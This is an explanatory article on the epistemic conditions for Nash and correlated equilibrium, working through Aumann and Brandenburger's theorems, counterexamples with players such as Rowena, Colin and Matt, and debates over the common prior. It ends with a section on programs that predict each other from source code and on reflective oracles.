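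The same reasoning rules out correlation in Matt's conjecture. If he thought that Rowena and Colin tended to show the same side, a common prior would usually require Rowena to think Colin was more likely to show heads when she showed heads herself. Her expectations would then depend on her action, so the others could not all know them. The only exception is when Matt's correlated belief reflects information that Rowena lacks, but then his own conjecture is unlikely to be common knowledge. The proof shows that no arrangement of information avoids both problems.

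### Common knowledge of individual conjectures is not enough

Assuming common knowledge only of what the players think about each opponent separately would not be enough for Theorem B, even though the theorem's conclusion concerns only those beliefs. Aumann and Brandenburger show this with another three-player game, in which Rowena chooses U or D, Colin chooses L or R, and Matt chooses W or E.

| | Colin L, Matt W | Colin R, Matt W | Colin L, Matt E | Colin R, Matt E |
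|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rowena U** | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| **Rowena D** | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |

Rowena gets 1 from D whatever the others do. She gets 1 from U only if they choose (L, W) or (R, E). Each player has one type per action, and the common prior gives probability 1/4 to each of four states: (U, L, W), (U, R, E), (D, R, W) and (D, L, E). In each state everyone gets 1, the highest payoff in the game, so everyone is rational.

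Any two of the players' actions are independent under this prior. For example, U occurs once with L and once with R, and so does D. So whatever Rowena does, she thinks Colin is equally likely to choose L or R and Matt is equally likely to choose W or E. Colin's and Matt's conjectures about each opponent also give each action probability one half, and all these conjectures are common knowledge. But any two actions together determine the third. If Rowena chooses U and Colin chooses L, Matt must be choosing W.

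When Rowena chooses U, she is certain that Colin and Matt will choose either (L, W) or (R, E), so she expects 1 from U, the same as from D. If she thought their actions were independent, she would expect only 1/2 from U and would strictly prefer D. But Colin and Matt give U probability 1/2, so the individual conjectures can't form an equilibrium.

Here the players' whole conjectures are not even mutual knowledge. When Rowena chooses D, she expects either R and W or L and E, and neither Colin nor Matt can tell which of her two conjectures she has. Her action therefore gives information about her opponents' actions as a pair, but not about either one alone.

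The actions, however, are in equilibrium in all four states. At (U, L, W), for instance, no player could gain by changing their own action. In the four-state example of uneven matching pennies, the beliefs were always in equilibrium but the actions never were.

### Mutual knowledge of whole conjectures is not enough

Theorem A needs only mutual knowledge of the conjectures. With three players and a common prior, mutual knowledge doesn't even guarantee that they agree. Suppose Rowena will show heads if a die lands on 3 or 4 and tails otherwise. Colin learns only whether the roll is 1 to 3 or 4 to 6, while Matt learns only whether it is 1 to 4 or 5 to 6.

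If the roll is 1, Colin gives heads probability 1/3 and Matt gives it 1/2. Each knows the other's figure. Colin knows the roll is at most 3, so he knows Matt has learned that it is at most 4. Colin's figure would be 1/3 for any roll, so Matt knows it. But Matt doesn't know that Colin knows Matt's figure, because the roll might be 4, in which case Colin would think it possible that Matt had ruled out heads.

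If they state their probabilities aloud, Matt's 1/2 makes it common knowledge that the roll is at most 4. Colin would then be certain of heads if the roll were 4, so when he repeats 1/3, Matt can infer that the roll is at most 3 and change his probability to 1/3. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that such an exchange can last any number of steps, with both people repeating the same conflicting probabilities until the last step. Aumann and Brandenburger conclude that disagreement can persist under mutual knowledge of any finite order, where the second order means that everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on.

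Mutual knowledge is not enough even if the players happen to agree. Aumann and Brandenburger show this by returning to the game in which Matt bets on a match. Their belief system has three situations. In each, Rowena and Colin are equally likely to show either side, independently of each other. Matt has four types, E1, W1, W2 and W3, whose letters give their actions. The table shows the prior probability of a match and of a mismatch in each situation, along with Matt's type.

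| | The coins match | The coins don't match |
|---|---|---|
| **Situation 1** | 18/52, type W1 | 18/52, type E1 |
| **Situation 2** | 6/52, type W2 | 6/52, type W1 |
| **Situation 3** | 2/52, type W3 | 2/52, type W2 |

Rowena and Colin know which situation they are in, but Matt knows only his own type. If he is type W1, either he is in situation 1 and the coins match, or he is in situation 2 and they don't. The first is three times as likely, so he assigns probability 3/4 to a match. Type W2 assigns the same probability, based on situations 2 and 3. Both types assign probability 3/8 to each of the two possible matches and 1/8 to each of the two possible mismatches. Their expected payoff is 9/4 from W and 2 from E, so choosing W is rational. Type E1 is certain of a mismatch and type W3 is certain of a match, so they are rational too. Since Rowena and Colin are always indifferent, everyone's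 rationality is common knowledge.

Suppose the players are in situation 2, both coins show heads, and Matt is of type W2. Rowena and Colin know that he is of type W1 or W2. Both types have the same conjecture, so Rowena and Colin know Matt's conjecture. Matt thinks that the situation is 2 or 3. In both, Rowena and Colin are certain of W and give each side of the other's coin probability 1/2, so he knows their conjectures too. Each player's whole conjecture is therefore mutual knowledge.

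The individual conjectures also agree. Everyone believes that Rowena and Colin will each choose heads with probability 1/2, and the two of them are certain that Matt will choose W. But if Rowena and Colin chose independently with these probabilities, Matt would expect only 3/2 from W and would do better with E. So the individual conjectures are not an equilibrium, even though all the assumptions of Theorem A hold and the players have a common prior.

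Common knowledge fails at the next level, because Matt doesn't know that Rowena knows his conjecture. He gives probability 1/4 to situation 3, in which she would think he might be type W3, who is certain of a match. Adding further situations to the table, each a third as likely as the one before, pushes this failure to a higher level. If the players are far enough from both ends of the table, their conjectures are mutual knowledge to any finite order we choose, and the problem still remains.

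Under the prior, the coins match with probability 1/2, so the beliefs of Matt's four types, weighted by how likely each type is, must average to 1/2. If all his types had the same conjecture, each would have to assign probability 1/2 to a match. Types W1 and W2 can be overconfident and assign it 3/4 only because another type, E1, assigns it 0. Common knowledge of Matt's conjecture would rule out E1.

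### Why the prior has to be common

The same game also shows what can happen without a common prior. Matt now has a single type, which chooses W, while Rowena and Colin each have one type that shows heads and one that shows tails. Rowena and Colin each think the other is equally likely to show heads or tails. Matt again assigns probability 3/8 to each way of matching and 1/8 to each mismatch.

No player's beliefs vary from state to state, so the players' full conjectures about their opponents are common knowledge. The game and everyone's rationality are also common knowledge, and the players' conjectures about each individual player agree. But W is not a best response when the opponents choose independently, with probability one half on each action, so the beliefs are not an equilibrium.

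No common prior could produce these beliefs. Matt has only one type, so learning it tells him nothing, and his beliefs would have to be the prior itself. But under that prior, if Rowena showed heads, she would assign probability 3/4 to Colin showing heads, not the 1/2 she actually assigns. In the earlier story, Matt believes Rowena and Colin had the same teacher, while they both think their choices are unrelated. Each player knows what the others think, and nobody has private evidence that would explain the difference.

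Rowena and Matt could bet on whether the coins match. Rowena would pay Matt 1 if they match, and Matt would pay her 2 if they don't. Matt expects to gain 1/4, and Rowena expects to gain 1/2 whichever side she shows. People with a common prior could not both expect to gain from such a bet once their expectations were common knowledge.

Dekel and Siniscalchi show that the result depends on what "common prior" means. In their models, a type specifies a player's beliefs but not their action. They give each player in Matt's game a single type and use a prior in which Matt chooses W, Rowena and Colin both show heads with probability 0.4, both show tails with probability 0.4, and mismatch in each of the two possible ways with probability 0.1. Because each player has only one type, learning it reveals nothing, so Rowena and Colin each expect the other to show heads with probability 1/2. Matt believes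 they will match with probability 0.8 and expects 2.4 from W. The players have a common prior in Dekel and Siniscalchi's sense, along with common knowledge of the conjectures and of rationality, but their beliefs are still not an equilibrium.

In Aumann and Brandenburger's framework, this distribution would not be a common prior for those beliefs. A type there includes the player's action, so a Rowena who showed heads would have to condition on that and give probability 0.8 to Colin showing heads. To recover Theorem B, Dekel and Siniscalchi require a prior under which, once a player's type is fixed, learning the player's action doesn't change the probabilities of anything about the others. They connect this condition with free will. Players who choose freely can't learn anything from their own choices, but players whose choices are predetermined might, unless the prior makes those choices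 sufficiently independent.

Common knowledge of the conjectures prevents a player's action from revealing new information only if the player's beliefs would have reflected that information. This condition is easy to miss in Aumann and Brandenburger's version because their definition of a type already includes it.

### Assuming agreement and independence outright

Theorem B uses the common prior and common knowledge of the conjectures only to derive agreement and independence. One could assume these directly instead, and Aumann and Brandenburger state a result of this kind as a remark. Let σ be a list of mixed strategies, one for each player. Suppose that, at some state, the players mutually know that they are all rational, that the game is *g*, that each player's conjecture about each opponent *j* is σⱼ, and that each player treats the opponents as independent. Then σ is a Nash equilibrium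 of *g*.

The proof is almost the same as for two players, because each player's conjecture is directly assumed to be the product of the other players' mixed strategies. It doesn't need a common prior, and mutual knowledge is enough.

Aumann and Brandenburger nevertheless consider the remark of limited interest. They wanted to find out what players must know for equilibrium to follow, and they think neither agreement nor independence has "the epistemic flavor that we are seeking". They also find independence dubious as an assumption when probabilities stand for personal beliefs, though not necessarily as a conclusion. Matt's suspicion about the teacher is coherent, and it would be arbitrary to forbid it just because Rowena and Colin choose separately.

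Brandenburger and Dekel had already derived equilibrium from independence in 1987. Their result doesn't assume agreement, but it requires something equivalent to common knowledge of the conjectures and a weaker form of common prior. The remark needs neither because it assumes agreement.

Dekel and Siniscalchi present a similar result as the straightforward extension of the two-player theorem. They note that agreement differs from the result's other assumptions because it relates different players' beliefs to each other. They consider both agreement and independence strong assumptions, and understand why others have looked for more basic ones. But they regard the theorems that derive agreement and independence from a common prior as negative results too.

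Which set of assumptions is easier to accept depends on the case. If Matt knows Rowena and Colin only as members of two unrelated groups, and everyone has seen the same statistics on each group, then agreement and independence are both plausible. Common knowledge of everyone's whole conjecture would be much harder to establish. If Rowena and Colin have a background in common, independence is no longer a safe assumption, but Theorem B doesn't allow for Matt's correlated conjecture either. It implies that players with a common prior can't have common knowledge of such a conjecture.

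## What follows if the assumptions are weakened or dropped?

Theorem B, the result for three or more players, assumes a common prior, common knowledge of everyone's whole conjecture, and mutual knowledge of the game and of everyone's rationality. On its own, mutual knowledge of rationality requires only that each player knows everyone is rational. But in 1999 the economist Ben Polak pointed out that if the payoffs are also common knowledge, Theorem B's assumptions make rationality common knowledge too.

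The proof of Theorem B explains why. When the conjectures are common knowledge, any action that a player takes with positive prior probability has positive probability in the others' shared conjecture about that player. Every such action is a best response to the player's own conjecture. If the payoffs are also common knowledge, every player is rational at every state that anyone considers possible, at every state that anyone thinks someone else considers possible, and so on. Lederman concludes in *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection* that Theorem B's conditions still imply common knowledge of rationality wherever theorists assume that payoffs are common knowledge. Several later theorems avoid this implication.

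### Agreement about actions instead of a common prior

A common prior has to account for everything the players believe, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. Yossi Feinberg showed in 2000 that such a prior exists exactly when there is no bet that all the players would accept. Some of these bets can't be settled. In Tsakas's example, Bob pays Ann 1 if she thinks Carol will probably choose L, and Ann pays Bob 1 otherwise. Only Ann knows what she thinks, and she has a reason to lie.

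Barelli (2009), in *Consistency of beliefs and epistemic conditions for Nash and correlated equilibria*, replaced the common prior with a condition called action-consistency, which concerns only bets on what the players do. A distribution *q* over states is action-consistent if, for every player *i* and every combination of actions *a*,

*q*(*a*) = Σₛ *q*(*s*) × *p*ᵢ(*a*; *s*),

where *p*ᵢ(*a*; *s*) is the probability that player *i* gives to *a* at state *s*. In other words, if we average a player's beliefs about the actions over all states, weighted by *q*, we get back *q*'s own probabilities for the actions. Every common prior has this property, but an action-consistent distribution may misrepresent what the players believe about each other's beliefs.

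Barelli also replaced common knowledge of the conjectures. The conjectures only have to be the same at every state in the support of *q*, which consists of the states with positive probability. These two conditions are enough for agreement and independence. Player *i* knows their own action *a*ᵢ, so at states where *i* takes that action, *i* gives the combination (*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ) the probability φᵢ(*a*₋ᵢ). At all other states, *i* gives it probability 0. Averaging over the states yields

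*q*(*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ) = *q*(*a*ᵢ) × φᵢ(*a*₋ᵢ),

which is the equation at the centre of the proof of Theorem B. The rest of the argument about agreement and independence is unchanged.

In Tsakas's statement of the theorem, the payoffs are fixed and the players mutually know, at some state in the support, that they are all rational. Taken literally, that isn't quite enough to get from these beliefs to an equilibrium. In uneven matching pennies, suppose Row shows heads and thinks Column is equally likely to show either side. Let *q* give probability 1/2 to each of two types of Column, one showing heads and one showing tails, both certain that Row will show heads. Row, however, thinks that a Column who shows heads would be of a third type, who wrongly expects tails from Row and is therefore rational. This *q* is action-consistent, the conjectures are constant on its support, and when Column shows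 tails, both players know that both are rational. Yet the beliefs are not an equilibrium, because Row's belief about Column is not a best response for a Column who is certain of heads.

The theorem holds if the players also know each other's conjectures at that state. It also holds if everyone is rational throughout the support, whatever they think of each other's rationality. At the state (D2, d2) of the earlier coordination game, for example, both players are certain of the actions (D, d), so a distribution that gives this state probability 1 is action-consistent. Both are rational there and their beliefs are in equilibrium, although each thinks the other may well be irrational. Polak's conclusion doesn't follow from Barelli's conditions, because players can give positive probability to states outside the support, where types can be irrational.

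Tsakas weakened the condition further by ruling out only bets on a single player's action. Players then still agree on the probabilities of each individual's actions, but may disagree about how several players' actions are correlated. In what Tsakas calls a correlated-belief equilibrium, each player has the right probabilities for every opponent taken separately, and best responds to a conjecture that may contain imaginary correlations. One example is the equilibrium in which Matt chooses W and believes that Rowena's and Colin's coins match with probability 3/4. He could hold this belief for a long time if he recorded how often each coin showed heads but not which tosses went together. With two players, or when every player's strategy is a definite action, a correlated-belief equilibrium is the same as a Nash equilibrium.

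### Conditions on only some pairs of players

The assumption that everyone knows everyone else's conjecture is implausible in a large group. In *Pairwise epistemic conditions for Nash equilibrium*, Bach and Tsakas (2014) therefore replaced Barelli's action-consistency, constant conjectures and mutual belief in rationality with pairwise versions, which they imposed on only some pairs of players.

If we draw a line between any two players who satisfy the pairwise conditions, the lines must form a biconnected graph, meaning one that stays connected when we remove any one player. Linked players agree about everybody else, and this agreement spreads along the lines. To show that all the other players have the same belief about Matt, we need a route between any two of them that doesn't pass through Matt, because he has no conjecture about himself.

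Ten players arranged in a ring satisfy this requirement with 10 of their 45 pairs linked. With three players, all three pairs need a link, because removing the middle player from a chain of three disconnects the other two. The theorem therefore doesn't reduce the number of pairs in the three-player examples, but it can when there are four or more players.

Two players without a link may consider each other irrational, so these conditions don't imply even mutual knowledge of rationality. This was also true of an earlier version, *Pairwise interactive knowledge and Nash equilibrium* (2012). Lederman separated beliefs about rationality from the graph altogether. It is enough that for each player, some other player is certain of that player's rationality, payoffs and conjecture. For example, among four players, Ann and Bob might believe each other rational, as might Carol and David, while each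 pair thinks the other pair irrational. Their shared beliefs can still form a Nash equilibrium.

### What common knowledge of rationality gives by itself

All these theorems still restrict how the players' conjectures relate to each other. Without any such restriction, the only remaining assumption is that players maximise their expected payoffs and know this about each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an entry revised in 2025, quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's view that this is all rationality can mean in a game. For Stalnaker, other people's acts are "just facts about an uncertain world", and what they want matters only as evidence of what they will do.

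Common knowledge of rationality implies that each player chooses a rationalizable action. To find these actions, we delete every action that is not a best response to any belief about the other players' actions, then every action that is not a best response to any belief about their remaining actions, and so on until no more actions can be deleted. In the version of rationalizability used here, a player may believe that the opponents' actions are correlated.

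Suppose we give each player in uneven matching pennies one more action. Column can now hide the coin, which always gives Column a payoff of −1. Row can guess that the coin is hidden, which gives Row 5 if the guess is right and −1 otherwise. Showing either side never gives Column a negative payoff, so hiding the coin is never a best response and we delete it. Row then has no reason to guess that the coin is hidden, so we delete that too. Heads and tails remain for both players.

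Brandenburger and Dekel proved in 1987 that the rationalizable actions are exactly those compatible with common knowledge of rationality. In *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality*, Halpern and Moses (2018) restate this result as the claim that an action is rationalizable if and only if a player takes it at some state of some model in which everyone is rational at every state. Every action taken in such a model is a best response to a belief about other players' actions in the model, so the deletion procedure never removes it. Conversely, each rationalizable action is a best response to some belief about other players' rationalizable actions, so we can build such a model by including, for each rationalizable action, a type that takes it and holds that belief.

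In uneven matching pennies, the procedure deletes nothing. Each player can have two types, one that shows heads and one that shows tails. Each type of Row is certain that Column will show the same side, and each type of Column is certain that Row will show the opposite side. All four types are rational, so rationality is common knowledge. But whichever types meet, exactly one player is wrong about what the other will show. Neither type of Row assigns the equilibrium probability of 1/3 to Column showing heads, and the model gives them no reason to.

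The theorem doesn't require a common prior, and these four types couldn't have one. Adding that assumption lets us conclude much more.

### Chicken and correlated equilibrium

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each most wants to go straight while the other swerves, and a crash is the worst outcome for both.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
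|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row goes straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two Nash equilibria in definite actions, in which one driver swerves and the other doesn't. In a third, each swerves with probability 2/3. Each driver's expected payoff is then 14/3, or about 4.67, and they crash with probability 1/9.

Suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and tells each driver only their own action. If Row hears "swerve", Column is equally likely to have heard either instruction. Row expects (6 + 2)/2 = 4 from swerving and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 from going straight, so Row obeys. If Row hears "straight", Column must have heard "swerve", and Row gets 7 from obeying and 6 from swerving. The same reasoning applies to Column, so neither driver gains by disobeying, and the distribution is a correlated equilibrium.

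Each driver expects (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5, which is more than in the mixed Nash equilibrium and more than the 4.5 they would each expect if they tossed a coin in public to decide who should swerve. Each still swerves with probability 2/3, as in the mixed equilibrium. The gain over that equilibrium comes entirely from the correlation between their actions, which prevents crashes and makes it more likely that exactly one driver swerves.

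Aumann's 1987 theorem removes the mediator. If the players have a common prior and are rational at every state, the prior probabilities of the action combinations form a correlated equilibrium, wherever the players' information comes from. For example, each type of Row who swerves finds swerving best given that type's beliefs. Averaging these types' beliefs, weighted by the prior, gives the beliefs of someone who knows only that Row swerves. Expected payoffs average in the same way, so swerving is still best given these beliefs.

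For Chicken, we can give each driver one type that swerves and one that goes straight, and use the mediator's probabilities as the common prior. Both drivers are rational at each of the three states with positive probability. But a driver's conjecture depends on the driver's own action. A driver who swerves thinks the other swerves with probability 1/2, while a driver who goes straight thinks the other swerves with probability 1. A driver who swerves therefore doesn't know which conjecture the other has. At least one driver swerves at each of the three states, so the conjectures are never mutual knowledge and Theorem A doesn't apply. The conjectures also don't form a Nash equilibrium at any of these states.

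Halpern and Moses state Aumann's results side by side to show how correlated equilibrium and Nash equilibrium are related. Common knowledge of rationality and a common prior lead to a correlated equilibrium in general. If the prior also treats the players' actions as independent, which the prior for Chicken does not, the result is a Nash equilibrium.

### One state or all of them

Aumann and Brandenburger describe the 1987 theorem as global and their own theorems as local. Theorem A concerns a single state, and the players may be irrational at other states as long as they know that they are rational at the actual one.

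Aumann's theorem concerns the probabilities of actions across all states, and assumes rationality at each one. A single state of Chicken therefore can't be a correlated equilibrium. If both drivers swerve, we can't tell from that state alone how often they would have done something else. The theorem also doesn't apply to the belief system that contains (D2, d2), because some of its types are irrational.

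The global approach doesn't need all of this rationality either. In 2008, Robert Aumann and Jacques Drèze asked what payoff a player can expect in a game with a common prior and common knowledge of rationality. Hellman (2013), in *Weakly rational expectations*, replaced both assumptions with rationality throughout the support of an action-consistent distribution. The next table applies the beliefs from Hellman's example to the version of Chicken above. Row has two types that go straight. The first number in each cell is the probability that Row's type assigns to Column's type, and the second is the probability that Column's type assigns to Row's.

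| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row goes straight (type 1)** | 1, 1/4 | 0, 0 |
| **Row swerves** | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1 |
| **Row goes straight (type 2)** | 1/4, 1/4 | 3/4, 0 |

Type 2 of Row is irrational, because they go straight even though they expect 7/4 from going straight and 3 from swerving. A Column who swerves assigns probability 1/4 to Row being type 2, so when Column swerves, the players don't even mutually know that they are rational. There is also no common prior, because a Column who goes straight is certain that Row isn't type 2, while type 2 thinks they are probably facing such a Column.

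Suppose Row and Column make a bet that applies only if Row is type 2. Row pays 3 to Column if Column swerves, and Column pays 2 to Row if Column goes straight. Type 2 and the Column who swerves both expect to gain 3/4, and nobody expects to lose. But settling the bet requires telling type 2 from type 1, which no observer of the game could do because both go straight. The beliefs are consistent if we consider only actions. Giving probability 1/3 to each of the three outcomes without a crash, with type 1 as the Row who goes straight, is action-consistent. All the types in its support are rational, and the actions have the same probabilities as in the mediator's correlated equilibrium.

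Hellman proved that his weaker assumptions always allow exactly the same expected payoffs as those of Aumann and Drèze. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player can expect only the value of the game, the amount that careful play guarantees. *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (Brandl and Brandt, 2023) lists Hellman's paper among the extensions of Aumann and Brandenburger's theorems, but Hellman's paper is about expected payoffs in correlated equilibria and doesn't give conditions for Nash equilibrium.

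### Players who are unsure of their own beliefs

In all the models so far, players know exactly what probabilities they assign. Lederman finds this unrealistic, since most people couldn't say at what odds they would bet on an election. Finding out could take more effort than it is worth, so it may even be rational not to know.

The assumption matters for the results. In one of Lederman's examples, Row and Column play the following game.

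| | Column chooses l | Column chooses r |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses u** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Row chooses d** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |

There are three equally likely states. Row always knows the actual state, and chooses u in states 1 and 3 and d in state 2. In state 1, Column thinks the state is 1 or 2. In state 3, Column thinks it is 2 or 3. In state 2, Column knows that it is 2. Column always chooses l. This is rational in state 2, where Row chooses d. It is also rational in states 1 and 3, where Column gives d probability 1/2 and so expects 3/2 from l and 1 from r. Row is indifferent between u and d, so both players are rational in every state, and their beliefs come from a common prior.

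The result is still not a correlated equilibrium. Row chooses u with probability 2/3, so if Column knew only that they were supposed to choose l, they would expect a payoff of 1 from l and 4/3 from r. Averaging over types, as in the proof of Aumann's theorem, fails because Column takes state 2 into account in all three situations. In state 1, Column assigns d probability 1/2 but doesn't rule out being in state 2, where Column would be certain of d. If Column knew their own beliefs, they would notice that they weren't certain of d and conclude that the state was 1.

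For Nash equilibrium, Lederman gives a result that needs neither a common prior nor any self-knowledge. Suppose all players have the same beliefs about each individual. Suppose also that for each player *i*, some other player is certain of four things:

- *i* is rational.
- *i* believes that their own payoffs are those of the game.
- *i*'s belief about each opponent is what it in fact is.
- *i* treats the opponents as independent.

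The shared beliefs then form a Nash equilibrium. This result resembles Aumann and Brandenburger's remark that one can assume agreement and independence outright, but it needs only one well-informed observer per player. The proof does not require self-knowledge because it uses only what one player believes about another.

Deriving agreement and independence from the players' information is harder. Lederman replaces self-knowledge with local balancedness. In a finite model, this condition requires that we can assign a weight to each set of states a player might consider possible, so that the weights of the sets containing any given state add up to 1. The same must be possible within any event that the player believes whenever it is true. In the example, the weights are 1 for {1, 2}, −1 for {2} and 1 for {2, 3}. Lederman's theorem about Nash equilibrium, where conjectures are constant across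 the relevant states, allows negative weights, but one of the theorems about correlated equilibrium requires positive weights. The theorems therefore don't require perfect self-knowledge, but Lederman admits that local balancedness has no clear interpretation in terms of what players believe, and it would be difficult to check whether real people satisfy it.

### Is a common prior reasonable?

The common prior assumption separates correlated equilibrium from rationalizability, and Theorem B also relies on it. Aumann defended it with an argument, going back to Harsanyi, that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. On this view, if their probabilities differ, they must have learned different things.

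Stephen Morris argued in 1995 that individual rationality doesn't imply a common prior. Savage's axioms require a person to have some prior, but they don't determine which one. Two people can therefore see the same evidence and disagree without either being inconsistent.

In 1998 Faruk Gul questioned whether the prior had any meaning. In Savage's theory, we infer people's probabilities from the bets they would accept. But a player in one of these models already knows their own type, and there may never have been an earlier time when they didn't know it and could have bet according to the prior. Aumann replied the same year that the assumption makes sense without such a time, as a condition on players' current beliefs. Feinberg's theorem about bets supports this reply, because it describes the condition entirely in terms of current beliefs.

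Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, considers Aumann's defence purely formal. Savage's probabilities concern things that don't depend on the decision-maker's choice, while the prior in Aumann's model also covers the player's own actions. Hédoin doubts that a rational player must have such probabilities, let alone share them with the other players, and suggests basing the common prior assumption on the idea that players reason in similar ways.

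The theorem about bets shows what players with a common prior would never do, but it gives them no reason to have one, so it answers Gul's question about meaning better than it answers Morris's question about justification. Hellman, citing work with Dov Samet, notes that the common-prior assumption is also fragile. In the four-state example of uneven matching pennies, both of Row's types give heads probability 1/3. If one of them gave it 0.34 instead and all other beliefs stayed the same, no common prior would exist. Action-consistency is easier to defend because anyone could settle the bets it rules out. But it too is a condition on how different people's beliefs fit together, and no player can satisfy it just by reasoning well.

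### Where could shared conjectures come from?

In *The Bounds of Reason* (2009), the economist Herbert Gintis argued that no principle of rationality leads players to common knowledge of each other's conjectures, and that social norms have to supply it. Hédoin describes how Gintis used correlated equilibrium to explain how norms do this. A norm works like a "choreographer" who observes some chance event and tells each person what to do. People follow these directions because doing so is in their interest if others do too.

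A set of traffic lights does this for drivers at a crossroads. With ordinary lights, though, each driver knows what the other will do, so the result is one of the equilibria in definite actions. To sustain the correlated equilibrium of Chicken, a norm would have to give each driver a private signal and sometimes leave them unsure of the other's. It is even harder to think of a norm that would make it common knowledge that Column shows heads a third of the time, while giving Row no further clue. Norms also don't explain how people came to expect each other to follow them.

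Ismail (2022), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, asked whether players could arrive at correct beliefs by reasoning alone, without assuming a common prior. He proved that, in general, players cannot all know that everyone is rational and that everyone's beliefs are correct. One of his examples is two people who want to meet but prefer different places, and the same reasoning applies to Chicken. Row knows that Column will correctly predict what Row does and respond rationally. Row therefore expects to get 7 by going straight, because Column will swerve, and 2 by swerving, because Column will go straight. So Row goes straight. Column reasons the same way and also goes straight. Each expected the other to swerve, so both had incorrect beliefs.

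The contradiction depends on an assumption that Ismail calls objective rationality: players must choose what is best given everything they know, including that the other player's prediction is correct. Row in effect assumes that Column's prediction would change with Row's choice, as if Row moved first and Column watched. This makes no difference in two-player zero-sum games, because the best strategy against an opponent who can predict it is also the safest one, and such strategies are already in equilibrium.

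Chicken produces no contradiction in Aumann and Brandenburger's framework. Suppose each driver has a single type, with Row going straight and Column swerving. Both are rational, both beliefs are correct, and all of this is common knowledge. If Row had swerved instead, Column's belief would have been wrong, since Column had no way of seeing the change. So a player can know that the other's belief is correct without knowing that it would have been correct whatever the player did. Ismail's theorem is therefore not an objection to Theorems A and B, but it does show that players can't work out which equilibrium to expect simply by assuming that the others will predict them correctly, because in Chicken that assumption gives each driver an argument for a different equilibrium.

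Brandl and Brandt avoid the question by making no assumptions about what players know. They consider rules that assign at least one combination of mixed strategies to every game, and impose three requirements:

- If a player has two actions with identical consequences, the player can divide probability between them in any way, and removing one of them changes nothing else.
- If the rule allows the same strategies in two games, it also allows them when a coin toss decides which game is played and the players have to choose before the toss.
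- An action that is better than all of a player's others, whatever the opponents do, has positive probability.

Only the rule that selects exactly the Nash equilibria satisfies all three assumptions. Rules that nearly satisfy them select only approximate equilibria, provided they also treat renamed actions the same way.

The theorem gives a reason to favour Nash equilibrium without assuming a common prior or common knowledge of anything. But a rule of this kind assigns a separate mixed strategy to each player, so the definition already excludes correlated equilibria such as the one in Chicken. It also doesn't specify whether the probabilities describe beliefs, populations or coin tosses, so it doesn't explain how Row could come to believe that Column shows heads a third of the time.

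## How can programs predict each other without contradiction?

In Ismail's version of Chicken, both drivers went straight because each assumed the other would predict them correctly. This problem is easier to state precisely when the players are computer programs. A deterministic program's source code determines what it will do, so a program that has its opponent's code seems to have all the information it needs to predict its opponent perfectly.

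### Two programs with each other's source code

Suppose Row and Column are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's code. They play ordinary matching pennies, where Row gets 1 for matching on either heads or tails. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, a basic result about computation, shows how to write programs that reconstruct their own code and each other's. Neither program has to contain a full copy of the other, which would be impossible because each would have to be longer than the other.

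Row could try to predict Column by running Column's code. If Column uses the same method, Row's copy of Column starts running a copy of Row, which starts running another copy of Column, and so on, so neither program ever shows a coin. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) compare this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by considering what Westley will think Vizzini thinks.

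Replacing simulation with a better way to predict wouldn't help in matching pennies. If each program predicted the other correctly and chose its best response, their actions would form a Nash equilibrium, but matching pennies has no equilibrium in definite actions. In a game where both programs want to match, simulation would also go on forever, but correct predictions would be possible because both could show heads.

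The economist Ken Binmore described the problem in 1987, in a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote. He imagined players who exchange numbers encoding their programs before the game begins. A perfectly rational machine should then be able to predict its opponents, since it has every detail of their design. A universal Turing machine, which can run any program, can do this, but it can't "simultaneously participate in the action of the game". Binmore concluded that perfect rationality is, in this sense, an unattainable ideal.

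### Why a halting oracle doesn't help

No program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that can. If Column is an ordinary program, Row could use a halting oracle to predict its move. Row would write a program that runs Column's code, stops if Column shows heads, and otherwise runs forever. Row would then use the oracle to check whether that program stops.

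But Column has the oracle too, and a halting oracle answers questions only about programs that don't use it. A stronger oracle could answer questions about programs that use the halting oracle, but not about programs that use the stronger oracle itself. At every level of this hierarchy, players can predict only players at lower levels. *New papers on reflective oracles and agents*, an April 2015 announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI assumes that its environment is computable, but AIXI itself is not computable, so it can't accurately model a game against another AIXI.

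No deterministic oracle can avoid this hierarchy, as Fallenstein (2014) explains in *Topological truth predicates*. If an oracle could predict every program that uses it, we could write a program that asks the oracle which side the program will show and then shows the other side. Either answer would be false. This diagonal argument needs only one program and no opponent.

### An oracle that can answer at random

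Mixed strategies remove the contradiction from matching pennies, and Fallenstein's November 2014 post applied the same idea to oracles. Its first version used the language of set theory. The oracle took two statements that couldn't both be true, such as "heads is strictly better" and "tails is strictly better". It had to identify whichever statement was true, and could answer at random if neither was.

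Paul Christiano replied that few people could follow the idea in that form. He had discussed a version for computer scientists with Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked it out with Jessica Taylor that April. Given a program, his oracle would return a number close to the program's probability of outputting 1. Fallenstein simplified this to an oracle that gives yes-or-no answers, and published the result with Christiano and Taylor in 2015.

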